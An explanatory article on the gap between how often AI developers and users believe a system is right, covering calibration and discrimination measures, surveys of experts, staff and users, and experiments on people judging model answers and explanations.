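# Gaps between developer confidence and user confidence in deployed AI systems

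## What it means for developers and users to differ about the same system

A confidence gap is the difference between how often an AI system's developer believes it is right and how often its users believe it is. Developers rely on their belief to decide what to release, for which uses and with what warnings, and users rely on theirs to decide which answers to act on without checking.

Suppose a system handles 80% of a certain kind of request correctly, while its developer expects 92% and its users expect 60%. The confidence gap, developer confidence minus user confidence, is 32 percentage points. The developer overestimates the system by 12 points, and the users underestimate it by 20. Now suppose the developer's advertising convinces users of the 92% figure. The gap falls to zero, but the system still handles 80% of the requests correctly, so the developer and the users now both overestimate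 it by 12 points.

Users can also be more confident than the developer. If the developer has tested the system properly and expects 80%, while users expect 95%, the gap is −15 points and is due entirely to the users' error.

Write R for the system's reliability, D for developer confidence and U for user confidence. Then

D − U = (D − R) − (U − R),

so the gap is the difference between two errors. It vanishes whenever the errors are equal, however large they are, and a survey that finds no gap has found agreement and nothing more. A gap can even widen because somebody learned something. With the developer at 92% and users at 95%, the gap is only −3 points. Better testing brings the developer down to the true 80%, and the gap grows to −15.

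Persuasion of the kind in the first example does work on real users. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) gave each of 162 American crowdworkers one of six GPT or Claude models. A landing page first described the model accurately or presented it as a stronger or weaker member of its family. Before using the model, the oversold group rated its intelligence at 5.46 on a seven-point scale and the undersold group at 4.79. The participants then used it to make images, a job-application message and joke acronyms. Their ratings moved towards what they had experienced, but the difference between the groups did not fully close. The quality of the finished work followed the model's true tier and did not vary with the description. Participants rated intelligence and usefulness, not the probability of a correct answer, so the experiment does not measure how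 much a sales pitch changes that kind of confidence.

### Which task, and whose system

Reliability here means the share of a given kind of task that a system does correctly under given conditions, so it depends heavily on how people specify the task and conditions. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) argues that a reliability claim needs a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and evidence, and that the evidence holds only for the exact configuration tested. If the prompt, the model or a connected tool changes, the affected parts need retesting.

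Under one strict definition of failure, a right answer that follows from invalid reasoning counts as a failure, and a system that stops and asks for human review when its reasoning is incomplete counts as a success. A developer who scores tests that way and a user who only cares whether the final answer is right will report different figures for the same hundred answers, even though they agree on what happened in each case.

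The mix of tasks can also create a gap between developer and user confidence. In the opening example, suppose that 1,000 requests consist of 625 short ones and 375 long ones. The system gets 575 of the short ones right (92%) and 225 of the long ones (60%), for a total of 800 (80%). A developer who tests only short requests and users who send only long ones are both right about what they have seen, and the 32-point gap between them comes from the difference in tasks. The two figures are comparable only if both sides are judging the same kind of request.

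Some researchers define reliability more broadly. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) divide it into consistency across repeated runs, robustness when conditions change, predictability of failures and limits on the harm that failures do, all separate from average accuracy. The narrow sense is practical because a developer and a user can each put a probability on it, but it leaves out whether a system fails consistently on the same tasks, which users care about. Two systems can both succeed 80% of the time, one by always succeeding at the same four tasks in five and always failing the fifth, the other by having an 80% chance of success on every task. Rabanser and colleagues score the consistency of outcomes as (2p − 1)², averaged over tasks, where p is the success rate on a task. The first system scores 1 and the second 0.36. A user can learn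 not to give the first system the task it fails, but can't avoid the second system's failures this way because they are equally likely on every task.

Strictly, a developer is a company that builds an AI system, or a person there who builds it, and a user is someone who relies on the deployed system's output without having built it. A programmer who writes software with an AI coding tool is therefore a user of that tool. Surveys often define these groups differently. Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, surveyed 250 end-users, 94 "AI builders" and 56 policymakers between October 2025 and April 2026, and their builders include product teams that integrate generative AI into products. Someone on such a team may well be the developer of the product and a user of the model inside it, so their answers cannot be taken as the opinion of the people who trained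 the model.

### Confidence, trust and reliance

Confidence is the probability a person gives to the system being right, either on one answer or across a kind of task. In everyday speech, people don't clearly distinguish confidence, trust and use. The usual way of separating them comes from *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of how people work with autopilots, process controllers and similar machines. *Trust in automation* defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable to a bad one. Reliance is the behaviour of handing over the task or acting on the output.

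Lee and See use a model from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour as far as circumstances allow. A probability belongs with the beliefs, and other factors can affect the later steps. An operator may trust a controller and still leave it switched off because there is no time to engage it, or because setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Workload and the operator's confidence in their own skill also affect whether they use it.

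Overreliance means acting on output that is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting output that is right. Lee and See describe cases of both. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers, which undermined the controllers' benefits.

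Trust scores do not show whether users overrely or underrely on a system. Raees and Papangelis (2026) make this their main criticism of the field in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments on people taking advice from AI. They argue that appropriate reliance depends on telling correct advice from incorrect advice case by case, and that a user's general attitude does not contain that information. For example, if a system gets 80 of 100 answers right, a user who accepts them all overrelies 20 times and one who rejects them all underrelies 80 times, though both might correctly believe that the system is right 80% of the time.

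How much people trust a system can differ from how much they rely on it. In the interviews and think-aloud sessions reported in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students trusted AI answers little but relied on them heavily, and did the reverse with human experts. The researchers attributed this to social barriers, since the students rated the experts' knowledge higher but found them harder to approach. A developer would have been wrong to infer high confidence from these students' heavy use of AI.

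"Confidence" can also mean how sure users are of their own decisions about when to rely on AI. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, found that explaining the risks of AI health information lowered trust without making users more sure of these decisions.

Model confidence is the probability that a model assigns to its own answer. A language model generates text by assigning probabilities to possible next words or word fragments, so researchers can often obtain the probability of the answer it gave. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared these probabilities with the ones people gave to the same answers. They use the term "calibration gap" for this comparison, which does not include developers' confidence. Developer confidence is an opinion held by people, and it can differ sharply from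 model confidence. For example, an engineer who has seen that answers with 99% model confidence are right 80% of the time should expect 80% of such answers to be right.

Chatbot users can usually judge a model's confidence only from the text it generates. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, distinguish the model's internal probability from confidence stated in words ("I am 80% sure") and from behaviour such as hedging or refusing. One of these signals can match the facts while another does not.

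### Measuring calibration and discrimination

People can misjudge how likely a system's answers are to be correct in two ways. The probabilities they assign can be too high or too low, which is a failure of calibration, or can fail to separate right answers from wrong ones, which is a failure of discrimination. Both have standard measures, and the same formulas apply whether the probabilities come from a user, a developer or a model.

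For calibration the measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. Sort N answers into M bins by the confidence each received. In each bin, take the difference between the share of correct answers and the average confidence, ignore its sign, and weight it by the bin's share of all answers:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here |B_m| is the number of answers in bin m, acc(B_m) is the share of them that are correct, and conf(B_m) is their average confidence. A calibration error of zero means perfect calibration.

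For discrimination the measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC. Pick one correct and one wrong answer at random. AUC is the probability that the correct one received the higher confidence, with ties counting as half. Brom and Weigang (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, write it as

$$\mathrm{AUC}=P(C^{+}>C^{-})+\tfrac{1}{2}\,P(C^{+}=C^{-})$$

where C⁺ is the confidence in the correct answer and C⁻ the confidence in the wrong one. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is what guessing would achieve.

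Suppose a user rates how likely each of ten answers is to be correct. The user gives five answers 90%, and three of those are correct. The user gives the other five 60%, and three of those are also correct. The error is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 in the first bin and zero in the second. Each bin holds half the answers, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.15.

Pairing each of the six correct answers with each of the four wrong ones gives 24 pairs for computing AUC. The correct answer has the higher rating in six pairs, the wrong answer has the higher rating in six, and the other twelve are ties, so AUC is (6 + 12/2)/24 = 0.5. The ratings are only moderately miscalibrated, but they do not separate right answers from wrong ones at all.

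The formulas printed by Steyvers and colleagues and by Rabanser and colleagues count only outright wins, with no half credit for ties. On these ten answers they would give 6/24 = 0.25, as if the user had ranked the answers backwards. Ties are common in practice. Jev, a commercial model that Brom and Weigang audited, returns probabilities rounded to two decimals and assigns exactly 1.00 to one option in about three quarters of its answers.

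Ratings like these cause losses once a person acts on them. Brom and Weigang show that when confidence is calibrated, the rule that minimizes expected loss is to accept an answer if confidence exceeds 1 − (loss from a check)/(loss from a wrong action). If the loss from a wrong action is five times the loss from a check, the threshold is 80%. The user in the example would then accept the five answers rated 90% and check the other five. Two of the accepted answers are wrong, so the total loss is 2 × 5 + 5 = 15 times the loss from one check, compared with 10 times if the user had checked all ten answers.

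ECE does not show whether people are overconfident or underconfident, because it ignores the sign of each error. It also depends on the choice of bins. If the five 60% ratings were 30% instead, with three of the five still correct, ECE would be 0.3 with two bins but zero with one, because the overconfidence and underconfidence would cancel. Small samples also inflate ECE. Five answers rated 90% can turn out 80% or 100% correct but never 90%, so even a perfectly calibrated person shows an error of at least 10 points in that bin. The ten answers in this example are far too few to judge anyone's calibration.

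A model can have good calibration but poor discrimination, or the reverse. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense describe a model that always reports 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but nobody can use its confidence to tell which answers are right. Servajean and Servajean (2026) describe the opposite case in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, a rater who gives 100% confidence to every right answer and 99% to every wrong one. The table applies both patterns, and two others, to 100 answers from a system that gets 80 right.

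| Ratings | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 60% on every answer | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 80% on every answer | 0 | 0.50 |
| 100% on the 80 right answers, 99% on the 20 wrong ones | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| 100% on 60 answers, all right; 50% on the other 40, half of them right | 0 | 0.88 |

The first row describes the users in the opening example, if they treat all answers alike. Telling them the true figure moves them to the second row, which is an improvement, but they still cannot tell which 20 answers to check. Only the ratings in the last row contain both kinds of information. Average confidence is 80% in both the second and last rows, so a confidence gap, which only compares averages, cannot distinguish them.

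### Closing the gap well

A confidence gap closes well when developers and users both bring their confidence closer to the system's measured reliability on the user's own task. Agreement alone is not evidence of this, as the advertising example showed, and neither is good average performance on tasks the user never brings. Lee and See use the term "functional specificity" for trust that follows the capabilities of particular functions rather than those of the whole system, and they expect it to reduce both kinds of misplaced reliance.

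Brom and Weigang's audit shows how much the user's own task matters. They used English requests to set a confidence threshold for Jev above which at least 95% of answers should be right. The same threshold met that target in eight of 51 other locales (combinations of language and region). A developer who quoted the 95% figure from the English tests would have reported those tests accurately but misled users in most of the other locales.

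If the system described at the start achieves 80% on the requests its users send, closing the gap well means that the developer's confidence falls 12 points and the users' confidence rises 20. If those users send only long requests, the measured figure is 60%, which already matches their confidence, so the developer's should fall by the full 32 points.

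## What surveys show about developers' and users' confidence

The surveys closest to measuring a confidence gap either compare AI experts with the general public or question one developer's staff and its users separately. None asked both a system's developers and its users how often that system is right. Experts rate chatbots far more highly than the public does, but that could reflect who the experts are and what they use chatbots for.

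### AI experts and the public

Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (April 2025) shows the clearest difference between specialists and everyone else. Among people who had used a chatbot, 61% of AI experts said it had been extremely or very helpful to them, compared with 33% of US adults. Among the same groups, 9% of experts and 21% of the public said chatbots were not too helpful or not at all helpful.

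Pew surveyed 5,410 adults from 12 to 18 August 2024 and 1,013 experts from 14 August to 31 October. Among the experts, 98% had used a chatbot, but only a third of the adults had, so the public's rating comes from roughly 1,800 people. Pew defined an expert as someone in the US whose work or research related to AI and who had written or presented work at an AI-related conference in 2023 or 2024.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly compilation of data on AI, reprints other answers from the same survey. For example, 73% of the experts and 23% of the adults expected AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs over the next 20 years. The wide gap in the 2026 edition is therefore the one measured in 2024. The same chapter also includes a Forecasting Research Institute comparison in which experts predicted much faster AI progress than the public did across 68 forecasts.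 Those forecasts are about future AI, so they don't measure how either group judges a system it already uses.

Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults for Pew's *Americans and AI 2026* from 17 to 23 February 2026. About half used chatbots, including a quarter who did so daily. The researchers asked the other half about five possible reasons for not using them. Majorities cited possible inaccuracy, lack of interest, privacy concerns and not knowing how to use a chatbot. Lack of interest ranked highest, with six in ten calling it a major reason.

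The confidence gap doesn't include non-users' distrust, because user confidence covers only people who rely on the system. That distrust could affect the gap later if non-users start using the system. If a chatbot's users expect it to be right 75% of the time, and an equal number of newcomers who expect 55% join them, average user confidence falls to 65% even though nobody has changed their mind. A trend in users' opinions can therefore reflect a change in who the users are.

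Gottfried and colleagues also asked how confident people were in their own ability to use a chatbot, and about one in five adults were extremely or very confident. This differs from confidence in the chatbot itself, because someone can be sure of their skill at using it and still think it is often wrong.

*From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 3,488 US adults conducted from 22 to 28 June 2026. Of those surveyed, 34% used chatbots for at least one of eight health-related reasons. Among these users, 47% found the health information extremely or very helpful, 48% somewhat helpful and 5% not too or not at all helpful.

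The 2024 figure of 33% covers chatbots in general among anyone who had ever tried one, while the 2026 figure of 47% covers health information among people who turn to chatbots for it, so the difference does not show a rise in public confidence. Neither question mentioned accuracy. Among all adults, 28% said they used chatbots to get health information quickly and 22% because they were cheap or free, and a quick, free answer can seem helpful to someone who does not know whether it is correct.

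### Anthropic's staff and users

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has surveyed both its staff and its users. In August 2025, when Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 were its most capable available models, it surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers (Anthropic, 2025). On average they used Claude in 59% of their work, but more than half said they could "fully delegate" only 0–20% of their work to it.

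Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* asked staff to estimate the percentage of their work that they "could currently fully delegate to Claude" and offered five bands of 20 percentage points each. The survey did not define full delegation, and Anthropic acknowledges that some respondents may have taken it to mean no checking and others to mean light oversight.

Even with a precise definition, the answer would depend on more than confidence. By Brom and Weigang's rule, the confidence a person needs before accepting output unchecked rises with how bad an error is compared with having to check. Suppose an engineer thinks Claude gets 90% of coding tasks right. For a throwaway script, where an error is twice as bad as having to check, the threshold is 50%, so the engineer can delegate. For code that customers depend on, where an error might be 50 times as bad, the threshold is 98%, so the engineer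 has to check the output. An engineer who mostly writes code that customers depend on would therefore be right to tick the 0–20% band, despite being 90% confident.

Interviews with 53 of the respondents fit this explanation. Engineers said they tended to hand over work that was low-stakes, easy to verify or boring, and kept most design decisions for themselves. Their employer ran the survey and asked for respondents' names. If that influenced the answers, it probably encouraged praise for the company's product, so the low delegation figure is unlikely to come from staff trying to please their employer.

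Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports on interviews that a version of Claude held with 80,508 Claude users in December 2025. A classifier, also built on Claude, sorted their answers. Unreliability was the most common worry, raised by 26.7%. The category included invented facts, fake citations and the burden of checking answers.

The interviewer asked whether AI could develop in ways that went against what people valued, not how often Claude was right, so the other 73% cannot be counted as confident in its accuracy. The share also depends on how the answers are coded. When Anthropic searched the same interviews in full for people who described unreliability as an obstacle to good decisions, it found 37%, about four in five of whom spoke from experience. Nearly half of the lawyers had encountered unreliability themselves, yet lawyers also reported the highest rates of actual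 benefit to their decisions. The answers concerned AI in general, including other companies' products.

A later survey asked users something closer to the staff question. For its *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), Anthropic asked Claude users what share of their work tasks AI could do entirely on its own today, and what share they expected in 12 months. The survey began in April 2026, and the final sample of about 9,700 people chose among five bands from "almost none" to "nearly all". Close to six in ten picked a higher band for the coming year than for the present, and over a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their tasks by then. People with at least 15 years of work experience put today's share about 10 points lower than people in their first year.

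Press reports of this survey are unreliable. The Decoder's *Half of Claude users say AI can already handle half their work* reports that about 33% of users said AI can handle 30% to 60% of their tasks, 14% said 60% to 90%, and 4% said their entire job. By those figures, about half of users said AI can handle at least 30% of their tasks, not at least half as the headline states. The article also reports that about 26% expect AI to do most of their work within a year, while Anthropic reports over 35%.

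The staff and user surveys are not enough to conclude that Anthropic's staff had less confidence in Claude than its users did (a negative confidence gap). The surveys were at least eight months apart, and Claude improved in the meantime. Staff estimated what they could delegate to Claude, while users estimated what "AI" could do alone, and many people would say that a system can do a task that they would not let it do unsupervised. Respondents also judged their own jobs, and the two groups did different work. The staff were engineers and researchers at an AI company, while about 30% of the users worked in computing or mathematics and 23% in management.

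The user sample probably overrepresents confident people as well. Anthropic left out respondents with fewer than five sessions in the period it examined, and those who handed whole tasks to Claude more often gave higher estimates of what AI could do. They may have learned what Claude can do by delegating to it, or they may have delegated because they already thought it was capable.

### Programmers and other workers

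Programmers who use AI tools are among the most heavily surveyed users. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer website for programmers, has asked about AI tools in its annual survey since 2023. Its *A look back before we look forward* (2026) puts the share using them at 44% in 2023, 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025. According to ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026), the 2025 survey ran from 29 May to 23 June and received 49,009 responses, and 47.1% of respondents used AI tools daily.

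Developers' distrust of AI rose along with their use of it. ITPro's *84% of software developers are now using AI* reports that 46% of respondents in 2025 did not trust the accuracy of AI output, up from 31% a year earlier. Developers may have become more wary as they encountered more errors, or the newer users may have been sceptical from the start. Surveys that take a separate sample each year can't distinguish between these explanations.

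Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), with 30,903 responses in all, states that more than 87% of respondents had some trust in AI output, compared with 31% the year before. The two figures are not directly comparable because the question changed. The 2026 survey asked how much people trusted the output of AI tools or agents as part of their workflow, and most of the possible answers included a condition. The 14,304 people who answered this question chose as follows.

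| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Trust it when the output is easy to verify | 48.0% |
| Trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
| Trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
| Do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| Trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or do not use AI tools | 0.5% |

The 87% combines the four answers that express any trust, including trust only for low-risk tasks. A programmer who distrusted the accuracy of AI output in 2025 could choose the most popular answer in 2026 without changing their mind. Someone who can easily check every output can work with a tool that is right half the time, so that answer is weak evidence of how often programmers think their tools are right. Only 6.6% would trust the output for important decisions, but the stakes affect that answer, as they do full delegation.

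Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that when these programmers develop with AI, 67% use it to generate code in areas they know, 61% to debug, and 20% to deploy, operate or troubleshoot systems in production. Their opinions therefore come mostly from tasks where they are well placed to catch mistakes. Their opinions also reflect several products, since the trust question covered all tools together. Among those using coding agents, 66% used Claude Code and 59% used GitHub Copilot.

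Respondents to these surveys are volunteers. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) notes that Stack Overflow recruits them mainly through its own website, blog and email list, so frequent visitors are more likely to take part. It also notes that the questions about AI use and professional programmer status both changed in 2026, which makes even the trend in use harder to follow past 2025.

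*One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, has a better sample and covers behaviour instead of trust. Epoch AI surveyed 1,106 employed US adults from 10 to 19 July 2026, using a panel that the polling company Ipsos recruits from randomly chosen addresses. Workers reported how they used AI for ten kinds of task, such as analysing data and maintaining records, and how much they edited the results. Across the tasks in which they used AI, workers said 66% of outputs needed at most minor changes. They used 6% of outputs unchanged, and majorly reworked or mostly redid 5%.

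High confidence is only one possible explanation for light editing. A worker may check an output carefully and find nothing wrong, or may not check it at all. Someone who misses an error leaves it in place, so overreliance and well-founded reliance produce the same answer to Epoch AI's question. Workers may also edit for taste, such as by rewriting a correct email in their own style. Epoch AI cautions that editing is not a direct measure of quality, and it found no consistent relationship between editing and time saved.

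Stanford HAI reproduces a University of Melbourne survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries, in which 53% of employees trusted AI for work purposes. The researchers measured trust by asking whether people relied on AI output in decisions and whether they were comfortable giving AI tools the information those tools needed. A worker who worries about privacy could therefore score low while thinking the system is nearly always right.

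### Why these differences are not a confidence gap

Pew's figures of 61% and 33% look most like a measurement of the gap, but they largely compare specialist users with ordinary users. They reflect developers' confidence only if the people who build chatbots answer as other AI researchers do. Pew's experts include academics as well as people in private companies, and possibly few of them built the chatbots they rated. A professor who studies medical imaging and drafts emails with ChatGPT, for example, would count as an expert but be only a user of ChatGPT. Answers differed by workplace on at least one question, with 61% of the university experts wanting more control over how AI is used in their lives, against 50% of those in private companies.

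The 28-point difference is also between shares of people, so it doesn't measure how much their confidence differs. Suppose people call a chatbot very helpful if and only if they think it is right more than 80% of the time. If every expert says 81% and every member of the public says 79%, the poll would show a 100-point difference, though their confidence differs by only two points. If the experts all say 99% and the public all say 81%, the poll would show no difference, though their confidence differs by 18 points.

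That example assumes that helpfulness follows reliability, which it often doesn't. Take a user who checks every answer and redoes the wrong ones by hand. If a task takes H minutes by hand, a check takes C minutes and the system is right with probability R, then the average time saved per task is

$$H-\bigl[C+(1-R)H\bigr]=RH-C.$$

Experts may check answers faster than other users, or bring tasks that take longer by hand. Either would raise their ratings of how helpful chatbots are, even if both groups agreed exactly on how often chatbots are right. For example, an expert whose task takes an hour by hand and five minutes to check saves 31 minutes on average with a system that is right 60% of the time, and will probably call it very helpful. A user whose task takes ten minutes by hand and nine minutes to check saves only half a minute on average with a system that is right 95% of the time.

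Experts and the public may also be using different systems. In February 2026, 44% of US adults used ChatGPT, about a quarter used Gemini and about one in ten or fewer used Claude, according to Gottfried and colleagues. Each of these products has offered several models. If experts choose stronger models or write clearer requests, both their higher ratings and the public's lower ones could be accurate for the answers each group receives.

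General attitudes to AI probably have some influence on confidence too. The experts in 2024 were more optimistic than the public on almost every subject, so their enthusiasm for chatbots may partly reflect enthusiasm for AI in general. Attitudes also affect who becomes a user. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 60% of adults who were more excited than concerned about AI used chatbots for health, compared with 21% of those who were more concerned. But this influence is limited, since adults under 30 are more likely than older adults to expect AI to harm society, yet younger Americans use it more.

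Together, the surveys don't establish whether developers or users are more confident, let alone by how much. Pew's results would suggest that developers are more confident if the experts it surveyed resembled developers, while Anthropic's would suggest that users are if delegating work to Claude meant the same as believing that AI can do it.

### A survey that would measure the gap

The table shows how far each of the main surveys is from asking both groups one question about one system's reliability.

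| Survey | Who answered | About which system | What they judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, 2024 | AI experts and US adults | Chatbots in general | How helpful they had been |
| Anthropic, August 2025 | Its engineers and researchers | Claude | Share of their work they could fully delegate |
| Anthropic, December 2025 | Claude users | AI in general | What worried them |
| Anthropic, spring 2026 | Claude users | AI in general | Share of their tasks AI could do alone |
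| Stack Overflow, 2026 | Programmers and other technologists | Any AI tool or agent | When they trusted the output |
| Epoch AI, July 2026 | Employed US adults | Any AI used for ten work tasks | How much they edited the output |

A matched survey would cover one version of one product, with its settings and connected tools fixed, and one kind of request, such as summarising a rental contract. The organisers would define a correct answer and collect 400 real requests from users who agreed to share them. Developers and users would read the same ten requests and the same definition of correctness, without seeing the system's answers. Each person would estimate how many of 100 such requests the system would handle correctly.

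The developers surveyed should be people who built or tested that product or decided on its release. The survey should report their answers by role, because an engineer who runs the tests and a manager who sells the product may disagree. The users should be a random sample of everyone who made that kind of request in the past month, including the light users whom Anthropic's survey left out. An outside organisation should collect the answers anonymously, so that employees don't have to put their names to opinions of the product that their employer will see.

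Independent specialists would grade the system's answers to all 400 requests, because otherwise the survey would show the gap but not who was wrong. OpenAI has done something comparable for its own staff's tasks by measuring how often its agents complete them. Respondents could also rate some of the answers, as in experiments on users' judgement, to show whether either group can tell right answers from wrong ones.

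Two extra questions would help explain the result. The first, on helpfulness and attitudes to AI, would show how closely those follow confidence. In the second, each group would guess the other's average confidence. Pew did something similar in 2024, when 79% of experts thought that people in the US interact with AI almost constantly or several times a day, while 27% of adults said they did so themselves. A developer that misjudged its users' confidence by as much would not know whether its warnings should raise or lower it.

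Such a survey would not need to be very large. If individual estimates have a standard deviation of s points in each group, the standard error of the gap between the two averages is

$$\mathrm{SE}=s\,\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_D}+\frac{1}{n_U}}$$

where n_D is the number of developers' staff and n_U the number of users. With s = 25, 132 staff (as many as answered Anthropic's survey) and 1,000 users, the standard error is 2.3 points and the 95% margin of error about 4.5. Raising the number of users to 9,700 only reduces the margin to 4.3, because the small number of staff limits the precision. Grading 400 answers from a system that is right 80% of the time gives a margin of about 4 points on its reliability. That is enough to detect a gap of 10 points and, if either group is off by that much, to tell which one.

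## How well users judge the reliability of what they receive

Surveys record what people believe about AI systems, but experiments are needed to test whether those beliefs are right. In experiments where people could not check an answer, they were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. Experienced programmers could check what their AI tools produced but still misjudged how much time the tools saved them.

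### Judging single answers

Steyvers and colleagues recruited 301 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant saw 40 questions that a language model had answered, read the model's explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions in subjects such as physics and history. GPT-4o mini, which the paper calls GPT-4o, answered trivia questions.

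Participants never saw model confidence. For trivia, the researchers measured it by asking the model whether its answer was true and taking the probability it assigned to "true". The table covers the 122 participants who read the models' default explanations. It uses AUC, the measure of discrimination on which guessing scores 0.5.

| Model | Share of answers right | AUC of model confidence | AUC of participants' estimates |
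|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 55% | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 50% | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini | 63% | 0.78 | 0.59 |

In pairs of one right and one wrong answer, model confidence was higher for the right answer about three times in four, while participants' estimates were higher for it about six times in ten.

Participants also overestimated how often the models were right. In the experiments with GPT-3.5, their calibration error was about 0.29, and it differed little between people who rated their own knowledge of a topic highly and people who did not. Part of this overestimate probably comes from how the researchers chose the questions. They selected questions spread roughly evenly across levels of model confidence, although the models had low confidence on few questions in the full exam set. A participant who expected GPT-3.5's usual accuracy would therefore have overestimated its accuracy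 on these questions.

The other 179 participants read explanations that the researchers had altered to begin with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Each kind came in three lengths. For GPT-3.5, the median was 115 words for the long version, 34 for the short one and 9 for the shortest, which gave only the answer and how sure the model was. Longer explanations raised participants' confidence but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUC on that task averaged 0.54 with the long version and 0.57 with the shortest, a difference too small to show that either was better.

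The wording also strongly affected participants' estimates, and answers that began "I am not sure" received the lowest probabilities. But the researchers had distributed the three wordings evenly across questions, so the wording did not indicate which answers were right. To estimate the effect of informative wording, they set two thresholds on model confidence and kept only the trials, about a third of the total, in which the wording happened to match: "not sure" below the lower threshold, "somewhat sure" between the two and "sure" above the upper one. For all three models, participants' estimates in those trials were better calibrated and separated right from wrong answers better than estimates based on the default explanations.

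No participant in the study used a system that matched its wording to its confidence. Users of such a system might learn that "I am not sure" is a useful signal and rely on it more than the participants did, or they might see it so often that they stop noticing it.

Better estimates of whether the model was right did not improve participants' own answers. After rating each multiple-choice answer, they gave their own, and 82% of the time they agreed with the model. In the GPT-3.5 experiments, they got 51% right, compared with 52% for the model. When they disagreed with the model, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. Knowing which answers to doubt helps only people who can find the right one another way, and most participants knew too little about the subjects to do that. Following the model was therefore their best policy even when they doubted it.

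Matching the wording to a model's confidence also helps users only if that confidence tracks accuracy, and results from 2026 are less encouraging than those for GPT-3.5. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found no clear difference between models' confidence in their right and wrong answers. The models gave some of their own wrong answers up to 60% confidence but rated the same answers close to zero when a user proposed them. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) tested commercially available models and found that their confidence exceeded their accuracy on average, although they were underconfident on the easiest tasks.

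### Explanations and false trust

Much stronger models have replaced the three that Steyvers and colleagues used, and many now write out their working at length, in what is called a reasoning trace, before they answer. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested whether these traces help people spot mistakes. The participants were high-school graduates who knew some science and mathematics but would struggle with JEE Advanced, the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. Each participant judged whether eight answers to problems from the exam were correct. The answers came from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, and four of them were correct.

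The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. One group saw only the answer. The others also saw the full reasoning trace, a summary of it, an explanation arguing that the answer was right, or one arguing both for and against it. Participants earned 25 cents for each correct judgement on top of a $3 fee.

| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference (points) | False trust |
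|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 | 43.6% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 40.9% |

In the study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw the trace accepted far more right answers than people who saw only the answer, and no more wrong ones. They told right answers from wrong ones as well as people who saw the two-sided explanation did. False trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was highest among people who saw no explanation. These figures do not support the paper's conclusion that traces and one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them, and that only the two-sided explanation improves their ability to tell right from wrong. The two-sided group did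 accept fewer wrong answers, which matters if acting on a wrong answer is much worse than rejecting a right one.

The groups were also too small to rank most of the conditions. Each group judged about 100 wrong answers, so the difference between two groups' acceptance rates has a 95% margin of error of roughly 14 points, even if every judgement is independent. The two-sided group's advantage over the answer-only group on wrong answers was only 7 points. The increases in accepted right answers from the trace and from the one-sided argument are better supported, because they are about as large as their margins of error.

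These yes-or-no judgements can be converted to AUC for a rough comparison with the earlier experiment. If people accept a share a of right answers and b of wrong ones, and ties count as half, then

$$\mathrm{AUC}=a(1-b)+\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[ab+(1-a)(1-b)\bigr]=\tfrac{1}{2}(1+a-b).$$

That gives 0.53 for people who saw only the answer and 0.60 for those who saw the trace or the two-sided explanation. With the best explanations from a reasoning model, people therefore reached about the level that Steyvers and colleagues found with default explanations from older models.

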